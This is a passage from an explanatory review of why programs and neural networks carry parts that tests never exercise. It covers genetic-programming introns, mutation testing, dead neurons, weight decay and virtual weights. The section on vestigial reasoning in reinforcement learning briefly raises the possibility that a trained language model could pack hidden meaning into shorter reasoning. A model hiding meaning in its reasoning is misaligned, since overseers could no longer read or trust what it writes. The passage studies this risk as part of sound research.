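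Collins (2006), in *Finding needles in haystacks is harder with neutrality*, calculated how hard the needle was to find. Two mentions of the same input cancel out, because *x* EQ *x* is always true. A formula therefore solves the task if, and only if, it mentions each of the 12 inputs an odd number of times. Of all the formulas with up to 100 operations, 0.003756% meet this condition. If a search simply drew 40,000 of these formulas at random, its chance of finding at least one solution would be

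1 − (1 − 0.00003756)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

Random sampling from the full set of formulas would thus have beaten the evolutionary search. Yu and Miller's random sampling failed because it drew instead from programs in the Cartesian format, which are mostly short. With 100 nodes available, the most common number of active nodes was about 10. Ten nodes with two inputs each can combine at most 11 different inputs, and the task has 12, so many of the sampled programs could not have solved it.

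Collins also tested a random generator that produces no introns. It found a solution about once in every 5,000 attempts, which gives a 99.97% chance of success within 40,000. Collins explains that part of this advantage is luck. Most possible formulas have the maximum of 100 operations and therefore 101 mentions of inputs. None of these can be a solution, because a solution mentions each of the 12 inputs an odd number of times, and 12 odd numbers always add up to an even number. The generator happens to draw few of these formulas because it picks all lengths about equally often.

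The parity result is therefore no evidence that drift is good at finding needles in haystacks, and Collins could not reproduce the 55% success rate. But the critique doesn't undermine Turner's freezing experiment, which compared searches that all used the same format, with scores that distinguished better programs from worse ones. Collins proposed that on tasks of that kind, the bias towards short programs might help, and might account for some of the success that others had credited to drift. The bias can't be the whole explanation, because freezing the inactive nodes makes the search worse without changing the format.

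Results from other evolutionary systems are just as divided. Galván-López and colleagues describe a mathematical analysis by Doerr and others of adding a layer of equally scored solutions to a search. On two problems, including the easy one of maximizing the number of ones in a string, the time needed grew exponentially. On a third, where the scores tend to lead the search towards wrong answers, the time fell from exponential to polynomial. Beaudoin and colleagues found a similar pattern in artificial test problems, where neutrality made hard problems easier and easy ones harder. Knowles and Watson, however, tested one redundant encoding on three problems, and searches without it performed better.

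Galván-López and colleagues concluded that results on neutrality were inconclusive. They attributed this partly to the lack of a single definition and to studies that added neutrality in radically different ways. Many studies also measured only whether the search succeeded, without examining what the neutral changes did. Researchers are still cautious, and *Analysing the Influence of Reorder Strategies for Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2024) says only that inactive nodes "may" improve the search.

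### Whether the connected code already worked

Even an inactive node computes something. In the worked example, B was computing *x*² before C read it, but only by chance, because selection had never acted on B. Inactive code would be a working routine in a stronger sense only if selection had shaped it while it was active and it had then been disconnected and stayed mostly intact. Goldman points out that an ancestor may have used a gene that is now inactive. Turner speculates that if the task changed and later changed back, a single mutation might restore the old solution.

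In practice, disconnected code seems rarely to become active again unchanged. According to Turner, earlier work had shown that Cartesian genetic programming seldom reconnects a formerly active node before that node has mutated. A rough calculation shows why. A routine of ten nodes has 30 entries, because each node has one operation and two connections. At a mutation rate of 3%, the chance that all 30 pass unchanged from parent to child is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. After a child has replaced its parent five times, the chance is about 1%. A search that runs for 100,000 generations leaves plenty of time for disconnected code to mutate.

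The freezing experiment also suggests that the search did not benefit mainly from recovering old routines. Freezing preserves a disconnected node exactly as it was, so it should have improved the results if recovery were the main benefit, but it made them worse. Atkinson and colleagues' rewriting rules provide even clearer evidence. When a rule needed extra nodes, it took inactive ones and gave them new operations and connections, so their previous contents were irrelevant.

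None of this rules out the occasional recovery of a working routine, and a routine could lose a node or two and still do something useful. Success rates can't show whether such recoveries happen, because a search would gain just as much from a lucky new combination as from an old routine. A direct test would trace the ancestry of a successful program, find each mutation that connected inactive code, and compare what that code computed just before the connection with what it computed when it was last active. Goldman and Punch's analysis of ancestors shows which parts of the list were ever in use, but not whether those parts still worked when they were reconnected.

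## Experiments on faults that tests fail to notice

Another way to measure how much of a program its tests check is to break something on purpose and see whether any output changes. Researchers have done this with evolved programs and human-written software, and tests miss many of the changes in both. This happens for several reasons, and some of the missed changes are harmless.

### Errors injected into evolved programs

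Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, evolved program trees to produce the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The fitness cases were the first 20 numbers. Programs could use the position in the sequence, the constants 0 to 3, addition, subtraction, multiplication and a lookup operation with two inputs. The lookup returns the program's earlier answer for the position given by its first input, or returns its second input if that position is invalid.

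Langdon ran evolution ten times for 1,000 generations with no size limit, then took one tree from each run. The trees had between 771 and 131,159 nodes, and five of them got all 20 fitness cases right. For every node and every fitness case, Langdon ran the tree again with a random 32-bit integer in place of the value at that node. The ten trees had 487,186 nodes in total, so Langdon injected 9,743,720 errors. The output stayed the same 99.7% of the time. Langdon calls this failed disruption propagation, because the error changes a value inside the program but never reaches the output.

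The errors that reached the output mostly started close to the root. The share of errors that remain after *d* levels falls roughly as *e*^(−*d*/*k*), where *k* is between 3 and 5 depending on the tree, so each level stops 18–28% of the errors that reach it. If *k* is 4, about 8% of errors remain after ten levels and fewer than 1% after twenty. No error that started more than 31 levels from the root changed an answer, although the trees were up to 663 levels deep.

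### How an error disappears

Langdon argues that errors disappear because computing destroys information. Addition turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and nobody can tell from the answer 8 alone whether the inputs were 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. An error disappears only where an operation gives the same result for the right value and the wrong one, as multiplication by zero does. Addition loses information without removing an error in a single input, because changing only one input always changes the sum.

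Take this tree, with three levels of operations and one input, *x*:

```
level 1:  output = P + Q
level 2:  P = x + 1     Q = R * S
level 3:  R = x + 2     S = x - 3
```

When *x* is 3, P is 4, R is 5 and S is 0, so Q is 0 and the output is 4. When *x* is 5, P is 6, R is 7 and S is 2, so Q is 14 and the output is 20.

| Injected error | Output when *x* = 3 | Output when *x* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20 |
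| Add 1 to P | 5 | 21 |
| Add 1 to S | 9 | 27 |
| Add 1 to R | 4 | 22 |
| Replace R with 1,000,000 | 4 | 2,000,006 |

A test with *x* = 3 misses any error in R, however large, because S is zero there, but a test with *x* = 5 catches it. If S were *x* − *x*, no test could catch the error, and R would be a global intron.

Langdon repeated the experiment, adding 1 to each value instead of replacing it, and got almost identical results. To find out why, Langdon looked at the errors that stopped at the same node in all 20 cases. A fifth of them stopped at a multiplication by zero. The rest stopped at a lookup, nearly always because it returned the same default value as before. Neither mechanism depends on the size of the error.

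The lookup also shows a weakness in the method. If its first input is already invalid, a random replacement will almost certainly be invalid too, since at most 19 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values are valid positions. The output then stays the same, although replacing the input with 0 might have changed it. A node's output can therefore stay the same under almost every random error and still change for one particular value.

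### Small, large and random programs

In the smallest tree, about 58 of the 771 nodes (7.5%) could change at least one answer. In a tree of 53,305 nodes, only about 17 (0.032%) could, so the larger tree had no more working code than the smaller one. Fewer than 200 nodes could change an answer in nine of the ten trees, and about 700 could in the other.

Langdon argues that depth matters more than size. Two of the trees had about 23,300 nodes each, but one was 220 levels deep and the other 360. Errors at 3% of the nodes showed in the output of the shallower tree, compared with 0.14% in the deeper one. These results fit the argument, but only the deeper tree solved the task, so depth may not be the only relevant difference.

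These trees had been bloating for 1,000 generations, which might explain why they were so insensitive. For example, some of their nodes sit beneath evolved constants. But Langdon's *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust* (2022) showed the same effect without evolution, in randomly generated formulas of 12,500 and 750,000 additions and multiplications. Even with 1,501 test cases, changes deep in a formula seldom affected the score, because rounding makes these errors disappear. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps only about seven significant digits, so adding either 1 or 2 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, and an error that turns the 1 into a 2 is lost. *Dissipative Polynomials*, by Langdon, Petke and Clark, reports that changes near the output are easier to detect.

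An injected error shows whether a part of the program influences the output, but not what that part computes. In the worked example, R could be a random number or a complete weather-forecasting routine, and the output for *x* = 3 would still be 4. The 99.7% figure is therefore not evidence that evolved programs contain hidden routines.

### Random changes to human-written software

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues randomly copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code in 22 human-written programs totaling over 150,000 lines. They altered only code that at least one test ran, and they counted changes that produced the same compiled program only once. On average, 36.8% of the changed versions still passed all their tests, a share they call the program's mutational robustness. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

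Poor tests explain some of the unnoticed changes. In ordinary programs, whose tests ran about 38% of the code, an average of 43.7% of changes passed. The average was 29.8% for benchmark programs with unusually thorough tests, and still 26.7% for four small sorting programs whose tests ran every instruction. When Schulte and colleagues tested one of the sorting programs only for crashes, without checking its output, 84.8% of changes passed.

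Many of the changes that tests fail to notice may do no harm. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 altered versions of a sorting program, all of which had passed its tests, and found that all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces they printed, ten had harmless changes to internal values, and six did extra work. But sorting is unusually easy to test completely, so this sample can't show how many of the changes to larger programs were harmless.

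Another of their experiments showed that programs that pass the same tests can differ in behavior those tests don't check. They planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, wrote a test for each bug, and set those tests aside. They then made 5,000 random variants of each program that passed all the original tests. In eight of the programs, at least one variant also passed one of the set-aside tests, which means a random change had fixed or avoided a bug.

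### What mutation testing measures

Software developers use the same procedure, called mutation testing, to grade their tests. They make many copies of a program, each with one small change, and run the tests on every copy. Each changed copy is called a mutant, and a test that fails on it is said to kill it. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants killed. A surviving mutant may reveal behavior that no test checks.

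No test can kill a mutant that computes the same function as the original. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, gives the example of reversing a compass heading. Adding 180 degrees to a heading of 90 gives 270, and subtracting 180 gives −90, which is the same direction. A mutant that subtracts instead of adding is therefore equivalent to the original. No general method can identify every equivalent mutant, so a developer often can't tell whether a surviving mutant reveals a gap in the tests.

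In the squaring program from the introduction, changing the global intron "return x + 7" to "return x + 8" produces an equivalent mutant. Changing the local intron "return 0" to "return 1" produces a surviving mutant that a test with input 101 would kill.

Schulte and colleagues collected figures from four earlier studies, in which 6–10% of mutants were equivalent. Those studies made different kinds of changes, so the comparison with 36.8% is rough, but it suggests that most of the changes that passed were not equivalent. Schulte and colleagues also object to treating every non-equivalent mutant that passes as evidence of a gap in the tests. A test that rejected a sorting program for printing an extra space would be stricter than the task requires.

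To kill a mutant, a test must run the changed code, the change must alter some value, the altered value must last until the test can check it, and the test must then do so. In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) followed 43,577 mutants in ten Java projects through these steps. In 85–93% of the test runs where values differed when the function containing the change finished, a difference was still visible when the test ended. Many of those tests passed anyway because they didn't check the affected value. On average, developers could have killed 41% of the surviving mutants by adding checks to existing tests.

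This is very different from Langdon's result. One reason is that a Java test can inspect many values, while a program tree has a single output. Another is that Du and colleagues did not count errors that disappeared before the function finished.

### Distance and the source of the expected answer

If an error is more likely to disappear the further it travels through a program, tests of single functions should miss fewer errors than tests of a whole program. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern for real bugs. It measured how often a bug changed a value inside the program without changing anything a test could check. In tests of single functions, the rate was 0% for 386 real bugs and 3.7% for 1,125 artificial ones. For 132 bugs in one program tested as a whole, it was 11.4%. Earlier studies, mostly of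 artificial bugs, had reported rates from 7.4% to 78%.

One of their examples shows how an ordinary operation can hide a bug. A line should compute *x* + 2 but computes 3*x*, and the next step keeps only the remainder after division by 4. For *x* = 5, the wrong value is 15 and the right one is 7, but both leave a remainder of 3. For *x* = 4, the values are 12 and 6, which leave 0 and 2, so the bug changes the result. The low rates for real bugs come from a biased sample, because Jahangirova and colleagues needed a corrected version of each program for comparison and so could study only bugs that somebody had already found.

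Canedo argues that tests are weak because of where they get their expected answers, not because of distance. The evidence comes from an air traffic simulator, where one test checks the width of the oval that a waiting aircraft flies and allows an error of 6%. A mutant reduced the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the oval 24% narrower, but the test still passed because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed. If a fault multiplies both the measured width *m* and the expected width *e* by *k*, then *km*/*ke* = *m*/*e*, and no input can make the test fail.

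When Canedo calculated the expected width from published flight rules instead, the tests killed 8 more of the 46 mutants, though Canedo cautions that all eight show the same symptom. Canedo also made the reverse change, rewriting a sound test of a timer so that it depended on the simulator's own timer. The test then failed to kill 4 of the 18 mutants it had killed before.

Canedo ran a further comparison to separate this explanation from distance, using a test that checks whether a terrain alert is on exactly when the aircraft is descending. One version of the test took the aircraft's vertical speed from the simulator, and the other calculated the expected answer independently. Both versions killed the same 21 of the 57 mutants in the alert code. Canedo then added mutants in the code that calculates vertical speed, bringing the total to 121. The first version killed 39 and the independent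 one killed 42, with all three extra kills in the vertical-speed code.

Both versions check the same alert at the same point, so distance can't explain the three extra kills. Canedo never measured distance, though, so the comparison doesn't show that it is unimportant. The difference is also small, and all the results come from one system by one author. Canedo's explanation can't account for the Fibonacci result either, because Langdon compared each output with the undisturbed program's, which an injected error could not affect. Errors can evidently disappear before they reach a test, or reach it and change the expected answer too. Canedo also found faults hidden by duplicated safety checks, where disabling one copy had no effect because the other still worked.

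Unlike the 35 altered sorting programs, most of the surviving mutants in the simulator's collision-avoidance code changed its behavior in ways that a test could detect. Of 253 mutants, 165 survived all the tests. Canedo examined a random sample of 30 survivors and found that 28 changed the behavior. Canedo then wrote a test requiring two aircraft on a collision course to receive opposite instructions, one to climb and the other to descend. The simulator already in use failed this test because it told both aircraft to climb if both were about to land.

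## Whether gradient descent should accumulate unused parts as evolution does

Gradient descent lacks most of the causes that fill evolved programs with unused code. Ordinary training doesn't reward padding, and a part that never affects the loss tends to freeze and shrink instead of drifting. Two causes do carry over in some form. Idle neurons leave a network's other weights more freedom, much as there are more long versions of a program than short ones. In reinforcement learning, a useless behavior can also be reinforced because it occurs alongside a useful one. The argument against unused parts also applies only to those that were idle throughout training. A part used only rarely during training can survive and still never run in a test.

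### Padding has nothing to protect

Ordinary training changes one network step by step, with no crossover or competing copies. Padding protected Stevenson's programs from single random mutations, but it would not protect a network, because gradient descent changes every weight that affects the loss, and adding a thousand silent neurons does not alter those changes. Removal bias has no counterpart either, because it depends on swapping branches of different sizes.

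A model can't gain parameters during training, because developers fix the number beforehand, but the share in use can still be small. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few specialized blocks of neurons. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion, or under 5%, are active for any one token. The choice of blocks varies by token, so being skipped for one token is little evidence that a block is unused on all inputs.

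### A silent neuron stops moving

For a neuron that contributes *a* · ReLU(*vx* − *c*) to the output, the gradient for *a* is proportional to the ReLU's value, and the gradients for *v* and *c* are proportional to its slope. When *vx* is below *c*, the value and slope are both zero, so that example doesn't change any of the three parameters. If this is true of every training example, the data never change them, and the neuron is called dead. According to *Synaptic Stripping* (2023), the usual cause is a large weight update, so dead neurons often appear early in training, when the learning rate is high, and persist.

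Mutation, by contrast, changes inactive nodes as readily as active ones. In the earlier Cartesian example, it turned an unused node into *x* × *x* before anything used the node's output.

Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, ran an experiment that comes close to comparing the two processes. Gradient descent usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes each step noisy. The researchers trained small networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits with ordinary steps, with only the noisy part of those steps, or with random noise added to all weights alike, which resembles mutation. The first two methods produced similar shares of dead neurons, while the third produced far fewer. The researchers' explanation is that batch noise disappears once a neuron is dead, whereas uniform noise keeps moving the neuron's weights and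 sometimes revives it.

A dead neuron can also revive if earlier layers change and send it different inputs, though Dufort-Labbé and colleagues saw few recoveries. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports a direct check. At step 50,000 of a million, the experimenters found the neurons that were silent on one batch and forced them to stay silent for the rest of training, apparently without harm. A silent neuron gets exactly zero gradient only with ReLU and similar activation functions. Smoother functions let a little gradient through, although neurons that use them can also fall nearly silent.

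### How fast weight decay shrinks an unused weight

Many training recipes include weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, give the rule for AdamW, an optimizer that developers often use for large language models. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

*w*(next) = (1 − *ηλ*) × *w*(now) − *η* × *m*/√*v*,

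where *η* is the learning rate, *λ* is the decay setting, *m* is a running average of recent gradients and *v* is a running average of their squares. For an unused weight, the last term fades to zero and only the shrinking remains. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the weight. After 100,000 steps, the fraction left is

(1 − 0.00003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ *e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

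*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) lists these settings for a run of 170,000 steps, which would leave less than 1% of an unused weight. But the result depends heavily on the training settings. If the learning rate falls steadily to zero over the 100,000 steps, its average is half as large and about 22% of the weight remains. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses no weight decay in its 100,000-step runs, so an unused weight would keep its full size.

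Decay can shrink the effect on behavior by a larger factor than it shrinks any single weight. In the introduction's squaring network, the extra term *w* · ReLU(*x* − 100) gave an error of 50*w* at *x* = 150. If all of that neuron's parameters shrink to 5% of their original values, the error becomes 0.05*w* · ReLU(0.05*x* − 5), or 0.125*w*, which is 400 times smaller. Developers often exempt biases from decay, in which case the 100 would not shrink. The neuron would then compute ReLU(0.05*x* − 100) and output zero until *x* passed 2,000.

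Weight decay also shrinks components that cancel each other out. If two identical neurons feed the output with weights of 3 and −3, their contributions sum to zero, so decay can shrink both weights equally without changing the output.

### How a rarely used part survives

Suppose a part has strength *w*, where 0 means absent and 1 is ideal. Training needs it on a fraction *p* of examples, and on those examples the full-strength part lowers the loss by *G*. If the loss still to be gained at strength *w* is *G*(1 − *w*)², then gradient descent with weight decay settles where

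*pG*(1 − *w*)² + (*λ*/2)*w*²

is smallest, which is at

*w* = *pG* / (*pG* + *λ*/2).

The part keeps half its strength when its gain *G* times the fraction of examples that use it equals *λ*/2, the penalty for keeping it at full strength. With *λ* = 0.1 and *G* = 5, this happens when 1% of examples use the part. It keeps 91% of its strength if 10% of examples use it, and 9% if only 0.1% do.

AdamW is much kinder to rarely used parts because it divides by √*v*. A weight that has received no gradient for a long time has a *v* close to zero, so the division magnifies the next gradient to arrive. In both of the recipes above, *m* fades by 10% per step and *v* by 5%. Adding up the steps that follow one isolated use gives a total push of about 5.8 learning rates, whatever the size of the gradient. If a use comes once every *N* steps, this push balances the decay when

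5.8*η* = *N* × *ηλ* × *w*, so *w* ≈ 58/*N* for *λ* = 0.1.

The network in *Lost in Backpropagation* is 4,096 neurons wide, so under a standard rule its weights would start at about 1/√4096, or 0.016. One use about every 3,700 steps is enough to sustain a weight of that size. Each step covers 65,536 tokens, so the part could persist if it were used once in roughly 240 million tokens.

That figure assumes the best case, in which every use pushes the weight in the same direction, no other input disturbs it, and the gradient is large compared with the constant that prevents division by zero. But even if the true figure were a hundred times less favorable, a test of a million tokens would more likely than not miss the part.

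In basic genetic programming, the fitness cases are the only inputs that shape a program, so selection has never acted on what a local intron computes. A neural network is usually tested on much less data than it was trained on, so a part that is idle on every test may be one that training built and maintained for a rare situation. That part could well work properly when the situation arises, but there is little reason to expect the same of an evolved intron.

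### Many settings of the weights, one function

The counting argument behind drift also applies to networks, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 100 neurons has more than 10¹⁵⁷ equivalent orderings. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it also leaves the function unchanged. These symmetries only relabel or rescale working neurons, so they don't produce unused ones.

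Idle neurons add another kind of freedom. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. The incoming weights of a neuron in use can vary much less. When a task needs only some of the neurons, the settings that leave the rest idle can therefore fill a larger region than the settings that use them all. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, makes this idea precise by measuring how much of the weight space lies near each solution. It shows that Bayesian learning, which weighs all settings by how well they fit the data, favors solutions with more of this freedom. Researchers have also found that curved paths of low loss often connect separately trained networks, so equally good settings need not be isolated points.

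This is the strongest reason to expect unused parts in trained networks, but gradient descent doesn't sample the settings evenly. The loss doesn't push it along flat directions, and weight decay favors small weights. Batch noise also affects which settings it reaches. According to *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025), this noise acts like an extra penalty on the size of the gradient, and in a simplified class of networks it leads separate training runs to the same internal representation, up to rotation and scaling.

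Gradient descent can nevertheless change a network's internals for a long time while its test results stay the same. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small transformer to do division in modulo-97 arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96. It got at least 99% of its training problems right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on held-back problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps before reaching 99% at about step 79,000. The regular internal patterns behind the final solution formed gradually throughout. Most of that change was neutral on a test that counts right answers. Unlike neutral drift in an evolved program, however, it was still guided by the optimizer, because both the loss and weight decay can respond to differences that such a count ignores.

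### Habits rewarded by association

Hitchhiking, the spread of idle code alongside useful code, has a closer counterpart in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training for many language models. The model writes complete answers and receives a reward for each. Training then makes everything in a high-reward answer more likely, including any reasoning the model wrote first. A pattern spreads if it appears more often in high-reward answers than in low-reward ones, whether or not it helped.

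A 2025 blog post, *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that much of the reasoning models write is left over from training in this way. Its main test uses a model that approves or rejects loan applications and earns reward for following a hidden rule, such as favoring Canadians. After training, the model's decisions matched the rule 99.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Andy Arditi, who had built the experiment with colleagues, then forced the model to decide without writing any reasoning. The match fell to 73.6%, or 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for reasoning.

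So the model could do much of the task without its written reasoning. Its error rate did rise from 0.5% to at least 18.7%, which the post attributes to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, but the rate could also have risen because the model relied partly on the reasoning. A second result supports the role of association more directly. Some of the hidden rules used other details, such as income. Training tended to make the model mention a detail more often if using it had initially coincided with correct answers, and less often if it had coincided with wrong ones.

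A commenter on the post doubts that useless reasoning would survive a length penalty, and the author agrees that a penalty would probably remove it. Nordin and Banzhaf's length penalty similarly removed introns. The author advises against using a penalty here because it might teach the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. The leftover reasoning is also visible in the model's output, so the experiment is not evidence of unused components inside the network.

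### Drift in evolved neural networks

Turner's experiments help separate the effect of the search method from the effect of what is being evolved. Turner used Cartesian genetic programming to evolve neural networks instead of ordinary programs, with mutations that could change weights as well as connections. Freezing the inactive neurons made no significant difference on any of 11 tasks. On eight-bit parity, for instance, networks from ordinary search got an average of 93 cases wrong and networks from search with frozen neurons got 95 wrong, whereas freezing had raised the errors of evolved programs by half. Rejecting mutants that only tied with their parents, which also blocks neutral changes to active parts, significantly worsened the results on five tasks.

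A shortage of inactive neurons doesn't explain this. About 32% of the nodes were active on the parity task in both systems, and doubling the number of available neurons didn't make drift useful. Turner suggests that weights allow small changes, so the search is less likely to get stuck and has less need of drift. If so, drift would help gradient descent even less, because its changes are finer. But the evolved networks made twice as many parity errors as the evolved programs, so the task wasn't easy for them. Turner accepts that harder tasks or longer runs might reveal a benefit.

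### The same picture from different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares an evolved network with one trained by gradient descent. The evolved network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose among 15 images to breed the next generation. Each image came from a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its color. Kumar and colleagues took a network that draws a skull and rebuilt it in a layered form that computes the same thing. They then reset the weights to random values and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

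The two pictures look identical. A network of this kind takes only pixel positions as input, so the picture is a complete behavioral test, but the networks are very different inside. The evolved network uses only 24 distinct internal patterns, most of the early ones symmetric, and changing one weight may open the mouth or close an eye. The trained network is a patchwork that isn't symmetric until the final layer, and changing any weight distorts the image.

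This is strong evidence that identical behavior can hide different internals, but it isn't evidence that either method leaves parts unused, because the patchwork produces the picture. It also isn't a clean comparison of evolution with gradient descent, because Picbreeder's visitors chose what interested them and had no fixed target. In a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley, cited by Kumar and colleagues, the same evolutionary algorithm was given Picbreeder images as targets and produced networks with far more neurons and connections than the originals. Having a fixed target may therefore matter more than the search method.

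Two later papers support that reading. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a network by gradient descent, then repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others and retrained the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric internal patterns. The original network had far more weights than it needed, though the removed ones may have been in use, since retraining could have made up for their loss. Sheppard and colleagues trained a network alongside a second one that learned to compress its internal activity, and penalized the first network when compression failed. With this penalty, gradient descent produced visibly more regular internal patterns in a network trained to reproduce a Picbreeder butterfly.

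Differences in networks' internals matter once training resumes. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) started with pairs of networks that had nearly the same outputs. They trained each network on part of its inputs, first towards a variation of the original pattern and then back to the original, and repeated this cycle many times. On the inputs left out of training, the networks with orderly internals kept the original pattern much better than the conventionally trained ones, provided that the variation suited their structure. Before the first cycle, the two networks in each pair would have scored about equally on a behavioral test.

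## Measurements of dormant and backup components in trained networks

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic measured what every connection in a small transformer does. Few connections did nothing, but most did very little. When the researchers removed the least effective 70%, the model's loss rose by only 0.01 nats, which means the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average.

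### Virtual weights and interference

The transformer has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its components communicate through the shared stream, a list of 256 numbers. Turner, Wu and Batson measured how strongly one token pushes the model towards another by combining the numbers the first token writes into the stream with the numbers the output stage uses to compute the second token's score. They call the result a virtual weight because it is calculated from numbers the model stores but is not itself stored. Other virtual weights start from a token's position in the text or pass through attention. For the feedforward layer, the researchers trained a second network to re-express the neurons' activity as 4,096 features, many of which have a recognizable meaning, such as Chinese text. In total there are about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times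 the number of parameters.

Training can't set the 16.8 million direct weights from one token to another independently, because they all come from about 2.1 million stored numbers. For example, suppose five tokens should each predict only themselves and the stream holds just two numbers. A natural arrangement spaces the tokens' directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Each token then has a virtual weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to each of its two neighbors and −0.81 to each of the other two. The ten weights of 0.31 make the predictions slightly worse, but reducing one means moving a direction, which changes other weights. Weights like these are interference weights, connections that exist because many things share a narrow stream and that are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. Olah, Turner and Conerly (*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, 2025) had already studied them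 in toy networks built so that the intended connections were known in advance.

In the trained transformer, the largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" pushes the model towards "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The connection acts whenever "IN" appears, for instance when the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, but the rest of the network outweighs it.

### What each connection contributes

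Turner, Wu and Batson gave each connection two scores. Effectiveness estimates how far the model's predictions would move without the connection. For a connection that feeds directly into an output token's score, it is

½ × the average of (*s* × *w*)² × *p* × (1 − *p*),

where *w* is the virtual weight, *s* is how active its source is, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the output token. If *w* is 2 and *s* is 1, the result is 0.5 when the model gives the token an even chance, but only 0.0002 when the chance is 1 in 10,000. A large weight towards a token that the model has already ruled out therefore achieves almost nothing. The "utions" connection is about a thousandth as effective as the best connections from "IN". The second score, helpfulness, is the average rise in loss when the connection is removed. For "utions" it is negative, so the model predicts slightly better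 without it.

About 5% of the virtual weights had no measured effect on the predictions over 537 million tokens. Removing the least effective 45% raised the loss by only 0.00015 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07 nats. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total benefit from the helpful ones was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones. The share of "unused" connections could be 5%, 45% or 70%, depending on how small an effect has to be to count as none.

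These percentages don't apply to the model's parameters. Nobody can delete a single virtual weight from the real network, because the parameters that produce it also produce thousands of others. When the researchers kept only 1% of the virtual weights, which is roughly the number of parameters in the model, the predictions became much worse.

The tests also used ordinary text from the same collection as the training data. Unlike a branch that never runs, the "utions" connection acts on every "IN", and its effect is hidden only while other parts of the network outweigh it. They might not outweigh it on an unusual input, and the study does not measure how often that happens.

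Anthropic researchers had earlier examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger commercial model. According to Turner, Wu and Batson, many of its virtual weights connect features that were never active together over millions of tokens. This is weaker evidence of disuse, because the researchers did not measure the weights' effect on the loss. A strong negative connection may even prevent two features from being active together, in which case the connection is in constant use. Millions of tokens is also a small sample compared with training, where one use in hundreds of millions of tokens may be enough to preserve a component.

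### Counts of dead and dormant neurons

A simpler way to look for unused parts is to count silent neurons. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita and colleagues (2023) looked for dead neurons in OPT, a family of language models from Meta, and found some neurons that were active only at the first few positions of a text, whatever its content. Someone who tested the models only on passages from the middle of documents would have counted these neurons as dead.

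*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar et al., 2023) used a looser definition. It counted a neuron as dormant if its average activity, divided by the average for its layer, was below a chosen threshold. In networks learning to play Atari games, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily throughout training. These networks had a fixed number of neurons, so they were using fewer and fewer of them. The idle share of evolved programs also rises, but mostly because the programs grow while their working core stays roughly the same size.

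An average can hide a neuron that matters only in rare situations. If a neuron is silent on 999 inputs and has 50 times the layer's average activity on one other, its score averaged over all 1,000 inputs is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, it counts as dormant, although it may be essential for that one input. The same problem arises with attention heads. An induction head, for example, continues sequences that have already appeared in the text, so it does little in text without repetition.

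Counts of inactive neurons have also become less informative. OPT's neurons output exactly zero when inactive, whereas the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models use smoother activation functions that rarely reach zero. A network's active parts can also deteriorate while the count stays the same. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Singh and Sajjad in which the number of inactive neurons remained stable after quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. But in a 2026 study by Duan, quantizing a Gemma model damaged 18.7% of its active features even though its predictions of ordinary text improved slightly.

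### Pruning and rare cases

Pruning goes further than counting by removing the apparently unneeded parts and testing what is left. Turner, Wu and Batson note that earlier researchers removed roughly 90% of the parameters of image networks, chosen by size, without reducing accuracy. The removed parameters weren't necessarily unused, because the researchers retrained the networks after pruning, which may have let the remaining weights compensate. Accuracy is also an average. If 50 of 10,000 test images show something rare and the pruned network now gets half of them wrong, accuracy falls by only 0.25 percentage points.

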